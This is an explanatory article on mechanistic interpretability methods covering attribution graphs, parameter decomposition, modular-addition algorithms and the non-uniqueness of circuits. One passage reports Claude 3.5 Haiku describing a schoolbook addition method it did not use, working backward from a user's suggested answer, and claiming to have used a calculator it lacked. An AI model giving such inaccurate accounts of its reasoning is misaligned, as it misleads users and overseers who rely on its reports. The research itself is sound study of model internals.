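The error terms guarantee that the substitute reproduces the original model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Error terms also have no inputs in the graph, so influence cannot be traced back past them. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest originated in error terms. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues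 could not trace why the model refused.

A better test is to disturb the substitute and the original model in the same way and compare the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Influence between pairs of features in the graph predicted the effects of ablations in the original model fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but the strength of a connection describes only the substitute until it has been tested in the original model.

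The graph also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention weights, because it treats them as fixed. Asked in what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active after the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised that option as correct, because that step depended on the attention weights.

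The choice of substitute also affects which parts an investigator finds. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specialised features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model passes the information from layer to layer, it hides that process.

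### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute architecture by dividing the model's own weights into pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that measures how strongly its input points along v and adds that amount of u to the output. There can be more terms than the original matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the original matrix minus the sum of these terms, and training keeps it small.

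A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies every piece by a factor

m = g + (1 − g)r,

with r anywhere between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact. A piece with g = 0 can be kept, deleted or weakened by any amount, and one with g = 0.4 can lose up to 60 per cent of its strength. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of r.

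Testing every combination is impossible, so the method draws some values of r at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to make the output as different as possible from the original's. Training reduces the damage from both kinds of ablation. It also penalises high values of g, so that as few pieces as possible count as important, and adds a second penalty for pieces that are important very often. Without the second penalty, two mechanisms that are never active together can end up in a single rank-one piece.

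VPD's test is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. The usual test allows the two cancelling weights of 1 and −1 to be treated as unimportant, because removing both has no effect. VPD counts both as important, because removing only one changes the output.

Rank-one pieces also avoid the coordinate problem. In the two-coordinate head, the query weights (1, 0) form a single piece. After the rotation, they become (0.71, 0.71), which is still a single piece, and deleting it has the same effect as before. In larger heads too, a change of coordinates turns each piece into another rank-one piece, and weakening the new pieces by the same factors as the old ones gives the same function. The scores therefore don't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes inside a head, although the decomposition still isn't unique.

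Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were used. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at a given token. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is not always the natural unit either.

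The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. Removing only Δ and keeping all the pieces gave a loss of 2.72. Random ablations of the permitted kind raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27 per cent of its training and 2.94 after about 12 per cent, so the pieces that count as important reproduce a noticeably weaker model.

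VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders that replaced all four MLPs when both had the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and evaluated the methods on the same objectives, although VPD still did better on objectives it had not been trained on.

One of their case studies shows that the separate effects of deleting learned pieces need not sum to the effect of deleting them together either. The model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Deleting one MLP piece lowered this to 0.158, deleting another lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. The separate falls in probability total 0.693, more than the joint fall of 0.501. In log probability, however, the separate falls total 2.05, less than the joint fall of 2.48. Whether the two pieces look partly redundant or mutually reinforcing therefore depends on the metric.

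### How much robustness to demand

The decomposition is much less robust to deliberately chosen ablations than to random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary improve its choice of r over more and more steps and measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
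| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that always gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, if computed in the usual direction. From 160 steps onward, the ablated model therefore does worse than this uniform model, because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. This happens even though the adversary could not alter any piece with an importance of 1.

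To explain why this kind of robustness matters, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that works as a lookup table. For every input in the dataset, they invent a piece that produces the right output on that input, and give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. They add one more piece, with an importance of 0 on every input, to make up the difference between the sum of the invented pieces and the real weights. Keeping only the piece with an importance of 1 gives the right output on every input in the dataset. But constructing the invented pieces doesn't require looking inside the model, so they reveal nothing about how it works.

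The stricter test can expose a lookup table in a decomposition of a model that computes y = 2x. For two inputs, the table could split the model's weight of 2 into two pieces of weight 2, one for each input, and a remainder of −2. On the input 1, the piece assigned to that input gives the right answer, 2, by itself. If the other input's piece is also left in place, the total weight is 4 and the answer is wrong. That piece was supposed to be irrelevant on this input, so the decomposition fails the test.

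Robustness also allows researchers to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still explain the outputs on both. Without that property, researchers could explain the outputs on thousands of prompts one by one and still be unable to explain the model as a whole.

The bracket prompt also shows how much the requirement can change an explanation. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that predicted the bracket with everything else deleted. They found a set of 14, which failed completely under adversarial ablation. A search that included adversarial ablations kept 162 pieces for a bracket prediction two tokens earlier in the prompt.

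Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless think that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A model may contain many circuits that are inactive on an input but still add a little noise. Suppose 500 such circuits each contribute +0.01 to an output and another 500 each contribute −0.01. The noise cancels, so it would be reasonable to call all 1,000 circuits unimportant. But an adversary could delete only the negative ones and shift the output by 5.

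To limit this, their evaluation makes the adversary use the same choices for all 128 text sequences in a batch. The adversary can then barely exploit noise specific to one prompt, so the very high divergences probably reflect real flaws in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

They admit they have no fully satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the intended use. For example, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology would delete the pieces that matter for biology and expect other subjects to be unaffected. The decomposition is robust enough for this if the deletion is unlikely to be one of the harmful combinations. The adversarial results show that harmful combinations exist, and the much milder damage from random ablations suggests that they are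 rare among random choices. But an editor doesn't choose pieces at random, so neither result gives the risk of a particular edit.

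## How can different internal routes produce the same output?

Suppose only two components affect an output metric. If they contribute 3 and 2 on one prompt and 4 and 1 on another, the metric is 5 both times. With 1,000 components, a metric of 5 fixes only the sum of their contributions, so 999 of the contributions could take any value if the last one made up the difference.

The metric also leaves out most of the final vector. Suppose that vector has two entries and the metric is the first one. The vectors (5, 0) and (5, 8) then give the same metric, although they may produce very different logits for other words. Different internal states can even produce the same complete final vector, since (5, 0) could be (3, 0) + (2, 0) or (4, 6) + (1, −6).

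A fixed model goes through only one sequence of internal states on a given prompt, but that sequence can contain two chains of computation that both support the answer. A model can also use different chains on different prompts, and separately trained networks can learn different methods for the same task.

### Two routes in a single run

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of both routes in the same run in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the routes with attribution graphs, which describe a substitute for the model, and then tested the two-step route in the model itself. When they suppressed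 the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much the step normally contributes. Suppose the two-step route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the direct link adds 2. After the swap, the two-step route adds 3 to "Sacramento" while the direct link still adds 2 to "Austin". The model answers "Sacramento", even though two-fifths of the original support came from the direct link. The researchers also chose how strongly to activate the replacement features, and had to activate them more strongly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

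Either route to Austin could produce the answer alone, but in Haiku's addition, two routes each supply part of the answer. For 36 + 59, one chain of features estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another computes the sum's final digit, 5, using only the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

These two arrangements should produce different influence scores. Two alternatives can both score low, as a component and its backup can. Both parts of the addition should score high, because removing either one would leave a sum with only about the right size or only the right last digit. Alternatives also exist at the level of single neurons. In 17 of 28 two-step questions, Yavuz could switch the answer by patching either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons.

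The model's description of its method doesn't reveal the route. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the attribution graph for that conversation contained the same features for the sum's rough size and last digit as before.

### Different routes on different prompts

Lindsey and colleagues also compared problems that Haiku answered with written, step-by-step working. One required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model working it out from the square root of 64. Another required 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and the user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. The graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine.

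To check this, the researchers changed the suggested answer in both problems. Haiku's working consistently ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but always ended at the correct answer in the square-root problem. When the researchers gave the cosine problem with no suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Similar-looking working can therefore come from calculating, guessing or working backwards from a target answer.

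These are individual examples, and the team got satisfying insight from its graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so we can't tell from the paper how common each route is. The graphs also don't show why Haiku used the suggested answer, because the team built them with the attention weights held fixed.

A model can also compute an answer that it could have memorised. Haiku completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active, which is consistent with adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998.

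In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the use of intermediate steps on a larger scale. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or giving the birth year of a film's director. They analyzed only prompts on which the model could do each step separately as well as the whole task, which left 12 tasks with enough data.

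The logit lens converts the running vector after each layer into logits as if it were the final vector. A prompt's score is 1 divided by the best rank the intermediate answer reaches at any layer. The score is 1 if the answer reaches first place and 0.1 if it gets no higher than tenth.

The scores clustered at the extremes, with 82 per cent of prompts either below 0.1 or at 0.5 and above. Nearly every prompt in the Spanish task showed the intermediate word, while almost none in the film task showed the director, although the model gave the right year. How strongly a task showed its intermediate answers was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the direct route isn't just a poor substitute for the two-step one.

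The direct route was more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding approximated the answer's output vector well (r² = 0.65). On those tasks, the model's mapping from question to answer may be simple enough for it to skip the intermediate step. A correlation across 12 tasks can't establish that this is the reason, but the other models tested showed a similar relationship.

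The logit lens detects only information stored in the same form as the model's output, so a low score doesn't prove that the director was absent. Khandelwal and Pavlick report that another decoding method and an intervention supported their conclusions. A high score shows that the intermediate answer was present, but the model may also have used a direct link. The Dallas prompt might well score high despite its shortcut.

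### Averages over mixed prompts

Researchers often average influence scores over many prompts to reduce noise. When the prompts use different routes, the average can describe none of them. Suppose component p belongs to the direct route, q belongs to the two-step route, and r writes the answer in both. Model X uses one route on half its prompts and the other route on the rest. Model Y uses both routes on every prompt. The table gives the fall in the metric when each component is missing:

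| Component | X, direct prompts | X, two-step prompts | X, average | Y, every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| q | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The averages for X match the scores for Y exactly, although the two models work differently. In X, r has the highest average score but isn't the most influential component on any prompt.

Averaging can hide a route that few prompts use. If 90 per cent of X's prompts use the direct route, q's average score falls to 0.4. An investigator who keeps only components that average above 1 would drop q, and the resulting circuit would fail on the other 10 per cent of prompts.

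In a real example from Khandelwal and Pavlick's results, the signal for the intermediate answer, pooled over all tasks, has a clear peak between the peaks for the input and the final answer. Someone who saw only this curve would conclude that the model generally works in two steps, but the film task, one of those pooled, shows no such peak. Separating the tasks solves the problem for the film and Spanish prompts, because nearly all the prompts within each task behave alike. It doesn't for the task of adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, where the scores are spread much more evenly. Even prompts that differ only in one number may therefore need to be sorted by what the model does on each.

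The average is still the right figure for some purposes. In X, permanently deleting p would lower the metric by 2 on average, matching its average score, but the whole drop would come from half the prompts. An investigator could see this in the individual scores, because p scores high exactly where q scores low. This check needs no extra model runs if the investigator has kept the score for each prompt.

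### The clock and the pizza

Separately trained networks can compute the same function in different ways. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms.

Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number. On an ordinary clock face, p is 12, k is 1 and w is 30 degrees. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found this kind of circular structure.

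The clock algorithm adds the two angles. Its logit for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can supply it, since a head multiplies attention weights by values and both can depend on the input.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. It needs absolute values to treat the two halves of a line alike, and an ordinary MLP can compute those without attention. The logit is

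|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, the two formulas give these logits:

| Sum | Clock: correct answer | Clock: next number up | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

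The clock's margin is the same for all three sums, but the pizza's shrinks as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. The pizza fails on 7 + 1 because those numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The trained networks compensate by running several circles in parallel, each with a different k, so that each circle is weak on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

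Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input vectors to tell the algorithms apart. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of those vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect and the gradients are identical. In the clock algorithm, the inputs are multiplied, so the gradient for one depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 in a network with constant attention and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention. They concluded that the first network had learned the pizza and the second had learned the clock. But an exact clock would average 0 over all pairs, because its similarity for inputs a and b is cos(w(a − b)), so the second network was some distance from an exact clock.

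The logits of the constant-attention network fit the pizza formula too. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, that formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The clock formula is wrong for this network but still fits fairly well because the two formulas share a factor. A good fit to the outputs is therefore only moderate evidence for a mechanism.

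### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though only approximately, and several circles together identify one. Their theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs.

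One account compares models that reach the same output by different routes to programs for breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points in order of distance from the start. One programmer might implement it with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled code could look very different. On this account, the clock and the pizza, two ways that models do modular addition, are different implementations of the same algorithm.

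Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the implementations are nearly the same as well. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, just after attention, where the two algorithms should diverge. Most of these inputs have the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

and in both kinds of transformer φ and φ′ tend to be equal. The team proves that if they are equal for every neuron, the inputs together form a disc, the shape that comes from adding the two positions on the circle. This is the pizza's representation. The researchers found the same disc in a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released themselves, where two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation.

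They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. On a measure of distance between distributions, the transformers with ordinary and constant attention differed by only 0.03. Networks that receive the two input vectors side by side differed from them by 0.17 and 0.20.

This is good evidence that the pure clock rarely or never arises in these networks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are the same. The same distance measure gave 0.78 on Zhong and colleagues' gradient test, a very strong difference according to the team's table. The two groups overlap, so the test misclassifies some individual networks. The team also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention transformers that respond to a + b, as the clock algorithm requires. Those transformers seem to use mostly the pizza's representation, with a little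 of the clock's.

The side-by-side network also raises the question of what counts as the same. It uses four coordinates instead of two, which keeps the two positions separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assign this shape and the disc to one family because adding the four coordinates in pairs produces the disc. But the addition loses information. On a 12-hour clock face, the inputs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both land at the centre of the disc, whereas the four coordinates keep them apart.

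Whether two routes count as different therefore depends on the level of description. The description "adds modulo 59" covers the clock, the pizza and a memorised table of all 3,481 sums. The description based on remainders excludes the table but covers both the clock and the pizza, which the logit formulas distinguish. A list of individual weights would distinguish even two copies of one network that differ only by a rotation of coordinates inside an attention head.

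The same issue comes up in language models. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, they found language-independent features that represent the word and the idea of an opposite, and other features that select the language of the answer. Of 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The prompts share a mechanism in outline, but a ranking of features by influence would differ between languages.

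An abstract description is useful for predicting what several networks have in common, such as how many circles they need. Influence scores belong to particular components, so scores from one network don't apply to another just because both use the same abstract algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues cut their networks down to a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The remainder description fits both networks, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict which sums each one gets wrong after pruning.

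## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) took the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters. They applied the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability to networks with only a few neurons and found that many incompatible explanations met them.

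An analysis can produce several explanations for two reasons. The model may have several working routes to the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently does for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour then has to find every route that produces it. Or the model may perform a single computation that several descriptions fit equally well. In that case the test is too weak to distinguish between the descriptions, and a better test should eliminate some of them.

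### One computation, two descriptions

The function XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it as y = (p + q − 1)/2, where p and q are neurons with these activations:

| x₁ | x₂ | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To describe the network as a logical algorithm, an investigator has to decide which activations count as "true". If any value above 0.5 counts, p means "at least one input is 1", q means "the inputs are not both 1", and y is true when p and q are both true. If only values above 1.5 count, p means "only x₁ is 1", q means "only x₂ is 1", and y is true when either of them is. These two different algorithms both give the right output on all four inputs. But the network has only one route to y, because it needs both p and q to compute it.

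An intervention shows that neither description is quite right. When both inputs are 0, p is 0 and q is 1. Overwriting p with 1, its value for the input (1, 1), gives y = 0.5, whereas the "at least one" description predicts 1 and the "only x₁" description predicts 0. Each description merges two of p's three values, although the network treats all three differently.

Causal alignment is a systematic version of this check. The investigator proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The investigator then copies a variable's value from the algorithm's run on one input into its run on another, does the same with the matching activations in the network, and compares the outputs. The score, called intervention interchange accuracy, is 1 if the outputs agree after every such intervention.

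### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates, as in the example above.

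They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms had perfect causal alignment with the network, and the search found 159 different mappings between the algorithms and the network's neurons. The evidence therefore did not single out one circuit, one meaning for its parts, one algorithm, or one location for a given algorithm.

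Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of aligned mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one aligned mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce them further.

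These counts partly reflect how the circuits were counted. If six connections make no difference to the output, each can be included or left out, so one perfect circuit becomes 64 perfect circuits. The 85 circuits may therefore include many trivial variants. The alignment result is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed the same causal test.

It's less clear how far the results extend to language models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its final layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. But those final layers again had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about the effect of scale. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which rules out more candidate circuits, but it also has far more parts that could form them.

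### Maps that do the computing

Causal alignment also depends on which maps the investigator allows. Suppose a layer holds only copies of x₁ and x₂. A map that can compute any function could calculate XOR from these copies, and the investigator would conclude that the layer represents XOR, even though the network hasn't computed it. A linear map can't calculate XOR, because no cut-off on a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

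*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports an extreme version of this problem. Sufficiently complex maps achieved near-perfect alignment in all the models tested, including models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose as the model's performance improved.

An algorithm that aligns perfectly with a model incapable of the task can't explain how the model does the task. A high alignment score is therefore informative only if the map is restricted. Recent methods allow only linear maps, on the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. A linear map might miss a concept that a model stored in some other way, but an unrestricted map would find the concept even if it weren't there. Restricting the map still doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues used maps that only sorted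 activations into 0s and 1s, and they still found many perfect alignments.

### Two subgraphs for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative explanations in GPT-2 Small. Their method trains a mask that keeps or deletes each edge in the model. The training favours masks that keep few edges, with the kept edges able to perform the task alone and the deleted edges unable to perform it. Deleted edges contribute zero, whereas many circuit methods replace them with activations from another prompt, which still carry information.

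To find an alternative to an earlier result, Chen and colleagues repeat the training with an added penalty:

penalty = (1/|E|) · Σ P(keep e)

The sum runs over every edge e in the earlier subgraph, P(keep e) is the mask's current probability of keeping that edge, and |E| is the total number of edges in the model. On the two-person names task, this produced two subgraphs:

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
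|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with only these edges | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only the other edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The subgraphs share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, both subgraphs in each pair had an accuracy of at least 91 per cent, and their overlap was 5 to 11 per cent.

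The overlap is much higher for nodes, such as heads and MLPs, than for edges. A and B share 64.2 per cent of the nodes that appear in either. But each contains around 70 per cent of all the nodes in the model, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

The team then ran the penalised search 20 times. On the names task, the resulting subgraphs had an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Together they used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. This overlap is far larger than chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues emphasise how small it is. Even four random subgraphs of this size would share only 0.02 edges on average, and the search penalised reusing edges. The 11 edges alone achieve over 90 per cent accuracy.

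The subgraphs found in Pythia-160M, the only other model tested, also had a small intersection, but they were larger and less accurate. On the names task, they kept an average of 6.8 per cent of the edges and gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time.

### The three-edge subgraph

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest set that still works. They found a chain of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they no longer found a subgraph with an accuracy above 80 per cent on the full task.

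Even so, the results suggest that none of the three edges is indispensable on its own. In the otherwise intact model, removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. This pattern is odd for a chain, because cutting one edge should already stop whatever passes along the whole chain. The effect of the second cut is therefore unexplained.

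Their other argument comes from splitting the prompts by the order of the names. The right answer is the second name in half of the prompts, such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Anna gave a ring to", and the first name in the other half. For each half separately, the search found sparse, accurate subgraphs that used none of the three edges. However, within each half the answer is always in the same position, so a subgraph can succeed by always choosing the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. The subgraphs for the separate halves may therefore be solving an easier task.

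The three-edge subgraph may not work the way the full model does either. Nothing in it feeds the queries or keys of head 10.7, so the head's attention can't depend on the prompt and is spread evenly over all the tokens so far. In their original study of the names task, Wang and colleagues found that this head normally works against the right answer by lowering the logits of the names it attends to.

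On its own, that behaviour could be enough to solve the task. If each mention of a name lowers its logit by 1, the two mentions of Anna lower hers by 2 and the single mention of Tom lowers his by 1, so the subgraph correctly ranks Tom higher. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the subgraph's structure. If it is right, the smallest working subgraph depends on a head that makes the right answer less likely when the model runs normally.

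### Found or constructed?

The same doubt applies to the larger subgraphs. Deleting 96 per cent of the edges changes the input to almost every remaining component, so an edge may carry different information in the subgraph than in the intact model. Training the mask could then build a working circuit from parts that the intact model never uses in that way.

This can happen even when contributions add. Suppose four components contribute +3, +2, −2 and −2 to the logit difference, and the answer is right whenever the sum is positive. The intact model has a sum of 1. Keeping only the +3 component or only the +2 component gives the right answer. Deleting the +3 component leaves a sum of −2, and deleting the +2 component leaves −1, so the model fails in both cases. The two components don't overlap, each works alone, and the model fails if either is deleted, which is almost the same pattern that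 A and B show. But the two components are not alternative routes, because the intact model needs both to outweigh the negative contributions.

The results for the deleted edges suggest that A and B aren't independent routes either. The edges outside A include 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet the model does no better than guessing when it has only those outside edges. Either B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or other edges outside A interfere with it. In both cases, the model couldn't use B in place of A after losing all of A. The training makes such a result more likely because it favours a subgraph whose removal destroys the behaviour.

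Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs are more than backup components. Backup heads stay largely inactive until the main heads are removed, whereas the subgraphs, they say, are already active when the model runs normally. They also note that the subgraphs distribute their edges very differently across the layers. But running B alone means deleting nearly all of A, so the test can't show what B does while A is working. The different distributions show that the subgraphs differ in structure, but not that the model uses each one as a separate mechanism.

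Bushnaq and colleagues object to learned masks in general, though they don't discuss these particular subgraphs. Researchers usually test a mask only by fully removing everything outside it, not with the partial and adversarial ablations that VPD uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think learned masks are very unlikely to pass that stricter test, and therefore unlikely to reflect the model's mechanisms.

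In the example with four components, the stricter test gives the right result. The +3 component alone fails when both negative components are restored, since the sum is then −1. The +3 and +2 components together always pass, because restoring the negative components at any strength leaves a sum of at least 1. No smaller set passes. In min(1, a + b) with both inputs at 1, however, a gives the right output whether b is absent, present or weakened, and the same is true of b. Both explanations pass because either input is sufficient. Partial restoration can therefore help distinguish redundant routes from surplus descriptions.

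### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that different circuits for the same task should be common. They assume that, for a given prompt, each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, so a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more subgraphs than distinguishable sums, at least two subgraphs must have nearly the same sum.

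Whether two subgraphs must give the same results depends on the number of prompts. The simplified graph in the proof has one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 Small, which gives about 6 × 10⁴⁵ subgraphs of the most common size. If the output metric has 1,000 distinguishable values on each prompt, 15 prompts have 10⁴⁵ possible results, so at least two of these subgraphs must give the same results. With 16 prompts there are 10⁴⁸, and a match is no longer guaranteed. The finer graph used in the experiments has about 32,500 edges and would extend the guarantee to more than 3,000 prompts if the contributions were still additive.

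Two subgraphs can also match each other and both be wrong. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that a pruned model's logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what it needs to prove. The main theorem also assumes that two matching edge sets with little overlap exist. It therefore describes what follows if a model has this kind of redundancy, and any evidence that GPT-2 has it must come from the experiments.

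### All subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz tested a narrower kind of non-uniqueness in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using questions that required two steps. One example is naming the killer of the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

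Yavuz then measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that switched the answer contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. The table covers the 28 questions on which patching the full group switched the answer:

| Model | Questions | Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each switch the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
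| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the original logit difference between the two answers was below 4, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and so treats this pattern as exploratory.

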